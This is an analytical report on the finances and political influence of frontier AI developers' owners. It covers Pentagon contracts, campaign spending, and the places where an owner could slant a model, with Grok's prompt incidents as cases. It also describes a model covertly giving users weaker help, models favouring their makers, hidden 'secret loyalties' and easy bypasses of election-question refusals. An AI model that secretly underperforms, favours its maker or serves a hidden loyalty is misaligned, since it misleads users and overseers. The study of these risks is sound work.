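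War does not necessarily make Palantir's owners richer. The United States fought Iran in 2026, and *Palantir-Aktie dennoch im Minus* (Walter and Kurschat, 2026) cites media reports that Palantir's software played a part. Yet in early November the shares were 12.6% lower than a year earlier, according to onvista, although they were almost 600% higher than five years earlier. Most of that rise came in 2025. Investors had already paid for a great deal of growth, since the shares cost 96 times the profit expected over the coming year.

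Anduril makes drones, missiles and the software that runs them, and it relies on armed forces more heavily than Palantir does. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $2.2 billion. In May 2026 a group of investors led by Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz valued it at $61 billion, double its previous valuation. By July it was discussing a funding round that would value it at about $100 billion. Jeans and Wang mention the war with Iran as background to investors' enthusiasm, but the timing alone does not show how much of the increase came from the war.

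Investors valued Anduril at $61 billion, about 28 times its yearly revenue. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter, was worth $130 billion in July, less than twice its yearly sales. Anduril's price makes sense only if its orders grow enormously, so its investors have a strong interest in larger military budgets. Two of the investors who would gain from those orders, Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz, also own parts of frontier AI developers, though neither firm controls one. Thrive is a major investor in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

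Budgets for autonomous warfare may well grow. Herbst (2026) reports in *The Charter* that the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for next year, compared with $225.9 million this year. All but $1 billion of the request depends on a special budget bill, so Congress may not approve that money, or the increase may last only one year.

### The $200 million contracts

In the summer of 2025 four frontier developers became direct suppliers to the Pentagon. In July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had received its award in June. The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes meant to "improve military advantage, military utility", among other aims. The work also covered intelligence,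 business and information systems, according to a statement by the office's chief quoted in Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money it has legally committed, often through an order for specific work. A payment is money it has sent. News reports usually give the ceiling, which can be a hundred times the obligation.

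The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, with $1,999,998 obligated. The department obligated the same amount to Google. HigherGov, a database of public contracts, also lists that amount for Anthropic and for the recipient of the fourth award, a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, which must have been acting for xAI. Across the four awards, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

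Breaking Defense (2025) considered OpenAI's award more solid than many technology contracts, whose huge announced sums are spread over years, because OpenAI was due to finish by July 2026. A month later, Breaking Defense reported that the full amount depended on the Pentagon exercising all its options. By 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov, the agreement's end date had moved to June 2027 and the total obligated was still $2.0 million. The only recorded change in the agreement's potential value was an increase of one dollar. The developers may have received more through other agreements or through orders that the Pentagon does not publish, but a "$200 million contract" does not mean that a developer has received $200 million.

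IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of AI contracts across the US government at $91.8 billion and the amount obligated at $7.2 billion, or about 8%. Brookings examined 1,743 contracts running from September 2023 to March 2026 and found a shift towards larger firms.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract ended in February 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that same weekend to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would offer the companies' products through GenAI.mil,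 an internal site that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used.

### How much the developers depend on the money

Government income can vary widely among frontier developers. The $200 million ceiling equals about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.29 billion. SpaceX gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, according to Semafor, which would be roughly $3.7 billion on 2025 figures.

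The 1.2% overstates how much Anthropic depended on the contract in any one year. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon had not committed most of it when it signed. Anthropic described the agreement as lasting two years, so even the full amount would average $100 million a year. The 1.2% also compares the full amount with only six months of revenue. If second-half revenue only matched the first half's, annual revenue would be about $32.6 billion, and $100 million would be 0.3% of it.

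| Anthropic's Pentagon contract | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million ceiling | Revenue in the first half of 2025, $1.16 billion | 17% |
| $200 million ceiling | Revenue in all of 2025, $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| $200 million ceiling | Revenue in the first half of 2026, $16.29 billion | 1.2% |
| $100 million a year | Twice the revenue of the first half of 2026 | 0.3% |
| $2 million obligated at signing | Revenue in the first half of 2026 | 0.01% |

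The contract's maximum value equaled 17% of what Anthropic had earned in the six months before signing. Its executives could have seen the contract as important then, and it became minor only because other sales grew so fast. A smaller developer, or one whose growth stalled, might find the same contract much harder to give up.

Anthropic had government customers besides the Pentagon. All its government contracts together bring in less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. At the 2026 revenue rate, that could still be more than $300 million, so Anthropic's government sales may be larger than the Pentagon contract suggests.

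The fifth of SpaceX's revenue that comes from government also doesn't measure income from conflict precisely, because it includes civilian work such as flights for NASA. But much of the rest is military. Herbst notes that SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 big national-security launches in 2025. Musk's 42% economic stake in the company corresponds to about $1.6 billion a year of its government revenue, before costs. An Anthropic founder's stake of 1% or 2% would have corresponded to at most $2 million a year of revenue from the Pentagon contract.

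Yet even SpaceX is becoming less dependent on the state. Semafor reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing over three years. That is $15 billion a year, about four times what SpaceX earned from the government in 2025. If nothing else changed, those payments would cut the government's share of SpaceX's revenue from a fifth to about a ninth. SpaceX has also warned investors that it might put its planned orbital data centres ahead of new government work.

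### Cloud services and Project Nimbus

Armed forces also buy storage, computing and general AI tools from cloud companies, which may know little about how their customers use them. The most disputed case is Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. Press reports put the project's total value at about $1.2 billion over an initial seven years, but neither company publishes how much it has actually received.

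Spread evenly over seven years, the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract would bring in about $170 million a year for the two companies combined. That is about 0.1% of their 2024 cloud revenue, which was roughly $150 billion.

Google says its Nimbus contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Critics reply that the customers include Israel's defence ministry, and that storage, translation and image analysis can help an army whatever the seller intended. Google fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after protests against the contract.

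Cloud services provide some of the best evidence that fighting can raise an AI supplier's sales. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI peaked in March 2024 at nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The increase began from a low base and was probably small beside Microsoft's total sales, but it is hard to explain without the war. Suppliers can also turn down such income, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

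### From the Nye Committee to today's critics

People argued about the owners of arms companies long before AI. In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the munitions industry and its part in bringing the country into the First World War. Over two years the committee questioned more than 200 witnesses, including members of the du Pont family, whose company made explosives, and the banker J. P. Morgan Jr.

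The inquiry was based on the argument that arms makers and their lenders earn more when governments arm themselves, so they can be expected to push countries towards arms races and war. They can do this through lobbying, bribery and alarming reports about rivals. The committee found plenty of evidence of such methods, including bribes to foreign officials and secret agreements between supposed competitors. It also found that American bankers had lent about $2.3 billion to the Allies and about $27 million to Germany before the United States joined the war, which gave the bankers a reason to want an Allied victory.

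The committee conceded in its report that the evidence did not show munitions makers to be the sole cause of any war. It still thought it dangerous to leave companies with such an interest free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity".

Employees have made a similar case about AI. More than 3,000 of Google's signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", as Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) quotes them. (It dates the letter to 2019, but they published it in April 2018.)

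More recent critics worry at least as much about power as about profit. Herbst recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning against the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex, and asks what happens to a government that hands its most dangerous work to companies it cannot do without. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda compares AI developers to the British East India Company, which began as a trading business and came to rule much of India with an army of about 260,000. No AI company has soldiers, but the comparison is most useful as a reminder that a company can gradually acquire a state's powers while its owners are mainly trying to make money.

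### Whether the income gives owners an interest in war

Anthropic gets under 1% of its revenue from government agencies and about a quarter from its five largest customers, so an owner who wanted more revenue would do better to win a few large business customers than to encourage a war in the hope of military sales. Anthropic is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every frontier developer depends on war for its income. The same argument doesn't apply to Palantir or Anduril, and it is weaker for SpaceX.

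A developer can need the government's goodwill more than its government revenue suggests. When the dispute with the Pentagon broke out, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that over 200 investors had put more than $60 billion into Anthropic. Mint reports that export restrictions in June led the company to disable two models for all its customers until the government relented. Owners therefore have a reason to please officials even when the government buys almost nothing from their company. That could mean helping with a war the government wants or keeping quiet about it, though they would have the same reason to support peace if the government wanted that.

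Two frontier developers have turned down military income. Google did not renew its Maven contract after the employees' letter, and it published a promise not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took over much of the work. Google removed the promise in February 2025 and accepted its $200 million agreement five months later. Anthropic refused only two uses of its models, not military work in general. Axios reports that the military had used Anthropic's models in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

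These refusals show that owners do not always put military income first, though refusing is easier when the income is small. Fortune (2026) observed that losing a $200 million contract did little harm to Anthropic, which then expected at least $18 billion in revenue for the year. Anthropic went on to earn nearly that much in six months. The larger danger was that other customers would leave, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still warns investors about this.

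A refusal may also change who supplies the armed forces more than it changes what they get. If owners who object to military work withdraw, the business goes to owners with fewer objections, whose companies then have an interest in more such work. That is roughly what the Nye Committee feared, and it can happen even if most AI companies want nothing to do with war.

Much of the income comes from preparing for war, whether or not one follows. The Pentagon's notices describe the 2025 awards as "fixed amount" agreements for prototypes, so a war would not have increased what the developers earned from them. Drone makers, by contrast, can sell more during a war because armies need to replace the drones they lose. Companies that charge by use, as Anthropic mostly does, could also earn more from heavier use in wartime if their military contracts were priced that way.

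A large war could also cost the owners far more than they gained from it. Anthropic's prospectus lists tensions with China and the company's dependence on chips made in Taiwan among the risks to its business. Other frontier developers depend on the same factories. A war over Taiwan might bring these companies urgent military orders while cutting off the chips they need to fill those orders.

Most owners of frontier developers therefore seem to have little financial interest in fighting. Some have a stronger interest in governments feeling threatened and spending more to prepare for war. That is less troubling than an interest in war itself, but it can still distort the advice officials receive. An owner who profits when officials overestimate a danger has a reason not to correct them, or to supply a model whose outputs never contradict their estimate.

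### Access, data and officials' holdings

For a developer with billions in revenue, access to government may be worth more than any contract payment. xAI won its Pentagon contract in July 2025, after Musk had spent months in government cutting federal contracts. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI also joined the government's central purchasing list, which made its products available to every federal agency. More recently, the Defense Secretary chose Musk and Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, to lead a Pentagon technology effort called Project Meridian with the former politician Newt Gingrich, according to Herbst. Musk's and Luckey's companies both sell to the Pentagon, and the posts give the two men a chance to influence what it wants before anyone writes a contract.

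Operational data could have a similar value. A company that sees how its drones fail under jamming, or which of its model's answers intelligence analysts reject, can improve its products in ways that a competitor without military customers cannot. The contract determines how much of this data a developer receives. Federal purchasing rules issued in 2025 generally bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent, but exempt national-security systems.

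Officials can have a financial interest too. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight found in 2025 that the White House adviser Stephen Miller had disclosed between $100,001 and $250,000 of Palantir shares. The holding creates a possible conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that he did anything to help the company.

### What owners spend on politics

Owners have shown political motives most openly in elections. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. In 2026, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, according to Mukunda. That is more than three times the roughly $8 million the Pentagon obligated when it signed its agreements with the four developers.

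It also exceeds what the three best-known AI specialists spend on lobbying. According to Mother Jones (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $11 million in 2025, more than ten times what they spent in 2023. According to a count that Herbst cites, three political networks with AI backers have raised over $300 million across the country this year.

OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, or their executives, backed different candidates in New York, so part of the $29 million offset the rest. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that much of the industry opposed. Mukunda nevertheless argues that the spending worked as a warning, because every American politician now knows that the industry will pay millions to defeat a candidate it dislikes. This is plausible but would be hard to prove, because politicians who drop a bill out of fear will seldom say so.

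Campaign money and control of a model give influence to different people. Anyone rich enough can pay for advertisements, including an investor with no votes in the company. An executive with few shares may be unable to fund a campaign but able to change a model's answers. Campaign money helps decide who takes office, though voters can still reject the candidate it was meant to help. After the election, a biased model could influence the work of whoever won.

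Campaign spending is also easier to see. US law requires political groups called super PACs to name their donors, although money can reach them through organisations that keep their own donors secret. Rivals can answer an advertisement, and voters know that somebody paid for it. An official reading a model's summary has no such sign that anyone wanted to influence the wording.

Owners could use campaign spending to protect their ability to shape models for political ends. A legislator who fears a multimillion-dollar campaign against her may decide not to support a law requiring developers to open their models to outside inspection. Without such a law, outsiders would find it harder to discover that an owner had shaped a model this way.

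## How an owner's political aims can enter a model

The argument's third premise is that the people who control the frontier developers can shape how their models behave on political matters. An owner would usually need staff to change a dataset, a rating guideline or an instruction. The method affects how many colleagues find out, how soon the model's answers change and what evidence remains.

### Six places to make the change

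No developer publishes how many people or how much time such a change would take, so the numbers below are estimates based on how the work is usually divided.

| Where | Who can order it | Staff who must know | Time to take effect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The head of the data team, or anyone above | A handful, though dozens may be able to read the filter | Months, until the next pre-training run ends | Filter code and datasets inside the company |
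| Post-training examples and ratings | The head of post-training, or anyone above | Several researchers; raters see only their guidelines | Days to weeks | Guidelines, examples and altered weights |
| Model specification | Senior executives | The policy staff and those who train the model to follow it | Weeks | Published versions, if the company publishes them |
| System prompt | Anyone with access to the live prompt | One | Minutes | A line of text and a record of the edit |
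| Sources the model searches | The head of the search product | A few engineers | Hours to days | Private ranking rules, but often visible citations |
| Safeguards for particular customers | Executives, or product and safety managers | A few engineers and the account's managers | Hours to weeks | Settings that other customers never see |

Choosing the training text has the deepest effect on a model, but it is the hardest method to control. If a data team drops several conservative newspapers as "low quality", the model learns less about the arguments those papers make. But the same arguments appear in thousands of other sources, and nobody knows how far the model's answers have moved until the training run is over. Musk has shown interest in this method. In June 2025 he said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, removing what he considered errors, and train a new model on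 the result. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a July post in which he complained that the internet has far more left-wing text than right-wing text.

Post-training allows more precision. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A guideline to prefer answers that mention the cost of regulation could therefore tilt the model's answers on subjects that no rater saw. Each rater sees only a few comparisons and some guidelines that may look harmless, so raters may not notice the political aim. Training changes the model's weights, but nobody can yet reliably work out the reason for a change by inspecting those billions of numbers.

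A model specification affects a model only once staff turn its rules into examples, ratings or prompts. An owner who wanted to hide a change would probably leave the specification as it is and alter the training that is supposed to implement it.

Changing the system prompt takes the least effort, but it is one of the easier methods to expose, because users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt.

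Many models now search the web before they answer, so a developer can influence their answers by choosing what they find. The effect may not be what the developer expects. Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia, describes a study by Hall and Miyazaki in which models recommended parties to Japanese voters. When the researchers let the models search X, the recommendations moved further left, although American experience would have suggested the opposite. The researchers also warn about models that retrieve articles from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify it as ordinary news media.

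Finally, a developer can sell one model with different restrictions to different customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as identical apart from the safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. Anthropic did this for security reasons, but the same arrangement would let an owner give a ministry a different version from the one journalists test.

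Most of these methods require several people to cooperate or keep quiet. Forethought expects this safeguard to weaken if AI systems replace the engineers, because a chief executive could then order a change without any other human knowing.

### Declared values, slant, partiality and secret loyalty

Suppose a finance ministry asks the model made by Fellmere AI, the invented company, whether to tax data centres. The model advises against it. That advice could reflect any of four things:

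- a declared value, if Fellmere has published a rule that its model should favour low taxes
- an undeclared slant, if the model consistently favours low taxes and Fellmere has published nothing of the kind
- partiality, if the model opposes this tax because Fellmere would have to pay it, but is relaxed about taxes on other companies
- a secret loyalty, if someone has built in a hidden objective to help Fellmere's founder, and the model gives whatever advice serves him while appearing to serve the ministry

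The ministry can allow for a declared value or buy from another company. It could detect the slant by asking the model about many taxes, and the partiality by comparing its answers about Fellmere with its answers about Fellmere's rivals. Both checks might miss a secret loyalty, because the model could behave normally until an answer mattered to the founder. A model can have more than one of these traits. A company could also declare its model's partiality, though it would have trouble selling the model.

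Published specifications are the main place to find declared values. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) compares what several developers have promised. OpenAI's specification forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see its Claude models as fair. xAI describes Grok as "politically neutral" and "maximally truth-seeking". *Corporate Loyalty* found no public statement from Google or Alibaba about how their models should handle conflicts of interest between the company and the user.

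Outsiders can check a declared value, but it can be vague or conflict with another. Anthropic's document also asks Claude to be cautious about actions that could cause the company reputational, political or financial harm. Finke and Casper see a tension between this caution and even-handedness, and suggest that developers state explicitly that a model should be impartial about its maker.

They also give three possible explanations for partiality. A company might train it into a model on purpose. It might also do so by accident, for instance by including employees' internal writing in the training data, since that writing is probably favorable to the company. Or a model that knows who made it might come to protect its maker's reputation without anyone having trained it to. In their experiment, models from four of seven companies showed partiality, but the results did not distinguish between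 these explanations.

### When a slant counts as an owner's aim

A slant is evidence of an owner's political aim only if three conditions hold:

1. The owner wanted the behaviour, and either ordered it or made the wish clear enough for staff to act on it.
2. Somebody's decision carried it out.
3. The behaviour follows the owner's view rather than the evidence.

Without the first condition, the slant could reflect an employee's politics. Without the second, the model could have picked up the owner's opinion from the internet, where wealthy people's opinions are easy to find. The third allows for honest corrections, such as when an owner improves a model by having the wrong date for an election fixed.

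Some political questions have no factual answer. For these, the third condition depends on whether the model's answer moved towards the owner's view when nothing had changed except that the owner was displeased.

The first condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns what someone wanted, and most owners keep their wishes about their models private. Musk often posts his, which is partly why the best-documented cases all concern Grok.

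### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found that its system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that a former OpenAI employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk had not been involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line. The second and third conditions hold, because someone added an instruction to exclude sources for criticising two particular men. Only xAI's account is available to judge whether the first holds. If Babuschkin was right, the employee may have been guessing at what Musk would want, which can happen in any company whose staff know the owner's opinions.

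On 14 May Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to questions on other subjects. Musk grew up there and had made similar claims. A South African court had dismissed the idea as imaginary in February. In a statement printed by IT-Online, xAI attributed the replies to an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Soon afterwards Grok also questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*.

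The first condition is again unproven, but the replies matched Musk's stated views so closely that xAI's explanation is hard to accept without more detail. xAI did not say who had edited the prompt or what happened to them. It promised to publish its prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it also promised to stop employees changing them without review. In July, members of a congressional task force were still asking xAI what had gone wrong, including whether it had followed a different process for the May update (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

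xAI itself made the July change, not a rogue employee. It told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". When asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question" (quoted by PolitiFact). xAI apologised and said that outdated code, not the underlying model, had made Grok too easily influenced by users' posts, including extremist ones. It also admitted that the code had given Grok unintended instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

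Musk had wanted a less cautious Grok, but there is no evidence that he wanted it to praise Hitler. The antisemitic output therefore does not meet the first condition, even though it followed from changes in line with his wishes. It is better evidence that a prompt gives little control over a model than that he aimed to spread antisemitism.

In the same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. The system prompt did not tell it to. xAI's explanation was that the model, knowing that xAI had made it, looked for the views of the company or Musk in order to match them. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If that account is right, the case meets the third condition almost literally but not the second, because nobody had decided that Grok should consult Musk. When Finke and Casper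 later gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about the episode and asked how to change their behaviour towards xAI, it replied that no changes were needed. (They chose this reply as an extreme example of partiality.)

The clearest case is a smaller one, involving a single answer from Grok. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. According to WBUR (2025), Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, a concern he has promoted for years. This case meets all three conditions: the owner announced what he wanted, his company changed the answer, and no new evidence on the question had appeared in the meantime.

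The New York Times looked for similar changes more systematically in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters used Grok's API, the connection for software developers, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They then repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. Because they supplied the prompts themselves, they could measure the prompts' effects separately from those of training.

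By 11 July the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage reprinted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version xAI sold to businesses, which ran without the prompts, was much more neutral than the one it offered the public.

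One of the questions was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer. In June, its reply to a user was that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support this, but Musk accused Grok of repeating the established media and promised a fix. With the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about deaths and the other is about incidents. But xAI made the change after Musk complained, and it went in the direction he had asked for.

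### What has come to light since

In November 2025 Grok began to rank Musk above almost everyone at almost everything. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* reports that Grok called him a better role model than Jesus and said a football team should have drafted him ahead of the quarterback Peyton Manning. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok, and there is no evidence that he asked for the praise. The answers were biased toward him, but so absurd that they probably embarrassed him more than they helped him.

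A test in October 2026 is more troubling because it concerned votes. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of 479 US races. When they chose a major-party candidate, xAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican about 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat about 97% of the time. The consumer apps declined to answer the question, but Parikh found simple ways to get around the refusals, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

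Grok's preference for Republicans seems to come from its searches, and GPT's preference for Democrats at least partly from its training. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT more often searched for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that when Parikh switched off search for 30 races, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, while GPT still picked Democrats in 24.

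Parikh ran a larger version of the test without search and with the candidates' names supplied. In 441 of the 479 races, Grok refused all three times he asked. But 林 (2026) points out in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that this version changed two things at once, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from removing search.

Nobody has shown that either model's choices came from an owner's political aims. Musk has spent heavily on Republican candidates, but there is no proof that he or anyone else at the company decided Grok should recommend them. Nor is there evidence that anyone in charge of OpenAI wanted its model to favour Democrats.

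The researchers did find a place where such a decision could be hidden. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) that they could neither see nor remove. This text may only contain instructions for using the search tool, but no one can rule out a political instruction without seeing all of it. xAI had promised in 2025 to publish Grok's prompts.

### Crude failures and hidden successes

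A sceptic can read the Grok record as reassuring. Users found the February instruction within days and noticed the May replies within hours. Grok also kept producing answers that contradicted its owner, Musk. One answer, given to Fortune in February 2025, was that he "amplifies disinformation". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that its answers on immigration and transgender issues were often contrary to his views. If Musk cannot make his own chatbot agree with him, the third premise looks weak.

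A common argument is that only failed attempts to bias a model towards its owner's politics become visible. If an owner did this skilfully, the model would produce no strange outbursts for users to post, so the known cases would be clumsy even if skilful ones were common. This argument is reasonable but dangerous, because someone could use it to treat a complete lack of evidence as a sign that an owner had succeeded.

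Outsiders can test for some of an owner's political influence on a model. They can ask successive versions the same questions, compare versions sold to different customers, or swap the party names in a question and see whether the answer changes. The better the test, the more a clean result should lower suspicion.

If 20 of 100 developers have hidden a political tilt in their models, a test that catches 60% of such tilts and never gives a false alarm will find 12 of them. Eight of the 88 developers that pass will still have a hidden tilt, so passing lowers the chance that a given developer has one from 20% to about 9%. A test that catches only 10% of tilts would lower it to about 18%. Repeated questionnaires may be good at finding a broad slant, but they are much less likely to find a model that behaves differently only for one ministry or on one contract.

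An episode at Anthropic in June 2026, unrelated to party politics, provides some evidence for the reply. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had Fable deliberately give weaker help with advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest from researchers, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

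Users learned about the restriction because Anthropic had documented it, and they may well not have found it otherwise. A developer can therefore release a model that withholds something from certain users without telling them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that companies might one day do this without disclosing it at all. However, withholding good code is simpler than steering political judgment, and a model that gives poor help on one subject is not necessarily able to persuade anyone.

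Owners can shape a model's political behaviour. The July prompts, each a few lines of text written by one company, moved more than half of Grok's tested answers in the direction Musk preferred. But so far the known cases have been rough and in plain view, and nobody has documented an owner skilfully manipulating a frontier model's politics.

### Aims that governments impose

Governments also want models to give particular political answers, and they can require those answers by law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could subvert state power or damage national unity.

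A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows how to put political aims into a model at several of the points an owner could use. Under the standard, developers should not collect training text from a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes forbidden political content. They should also keep at least 500 test questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those used in a test. It should refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. That set includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

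These rules openly meet all three conditions, with the government in the owner's place. An owner's slant affects one company's models, and a dissatisfied customer can go to a rival. China's rules apply to every company that offers such a service to the Chinese public, so switching suppliers inside the country doesn't avoid them. Liang controls DeepSeek, but he can't legally offer the public there a chatbot that ignores the rules.

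The United States has taken a narrower approach. President Trump's order of July 2025 applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it directs developers not to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Officials may make exceptions for national-security systems. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for removing the model.

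Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, and Vought's December 2025 guidance sets out what agencies should ask for. These disclosures could help expose an owner's aims. But because the order allows judgments that users can readily see, a company might argue that a slanted prompt is acceptable once the prompt is public.

The order's idea of neutrality also has political content. Its main example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no right-wing dogma. The administration had some grounds for complaint. Google's image generator, for example, had produced racially diverse pictures of white historical figures. But social scientists disagree about how much unconscious bias affects behaviour, and if a developer made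 its model avoid the concept to satisfy the government as a customer, the model's answers would reflect the government's view rather than the evidence. An owner who already wanted to move a model to the right could do so and describe it as compliance with the order.

### Whether any model could be neutral

"Neutral" can mean several things, and no model can be all of them at once. A model can't both treat the parties equally and follow the evidence when one party is wrong about a fact. It could reflect average public opinion, but that differs between countries. It could refuse political questions, but someone would have to decide which questions are political. A question about vaccines or the climate might count as science in one country and politics in another.

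Even measuring neutrality is difficult. In *Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models an abstract political questionnaire, and their answers were left of centre. When he asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums, they were closer to the centre and tended to favour the status quo. Language also mattered. A model from the French company Mistral approved 17% of the proposals when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh, which few people outside eastern Switzerland speak. Mistral is unlikely to have intended this or known about it.

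The third premise doesn't require a neutral model for comparison. Nobody needs to know what the greatest threat to Western civilisation is to see that Musk disliked Grok's answer to that question and that xAI replaced it with one he preferred. Outsiders can detect a change like this by comparing a model with its earlier version, if they kept a record of the earlier answers. A model that has leaned the same way since its release is harder to judge, because there is no earlier version to compare it with and every developer's model has some political lean.

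## What tests show about released models and their makers

Researchers can compare a model with other companies' models even when it has no earlier version. If one company's models treat that company unusually well, or favour certain political ideas more than other models do, the way the company made them is probably part of the reason. These comparisons cover many more models than the Grok incidents, but they seldom show what anyone intended.

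### How models discuss their own makers

Finke and Casper ran the most thorough test of partiality, on 21 models from seven companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about those companies, mainly from the New York Times and Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. The stories included OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data and a customer's complaint about a billing problem at Anthropic.

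Finke and Casper put each story to the models using 25 differently worded requests. Some asked whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive, and a few demanded a single recommendation. Other AI models then graded the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers kinder to the company. The graders were not told which company's model had written an answer. The researchers had preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods before running it, which left them less freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

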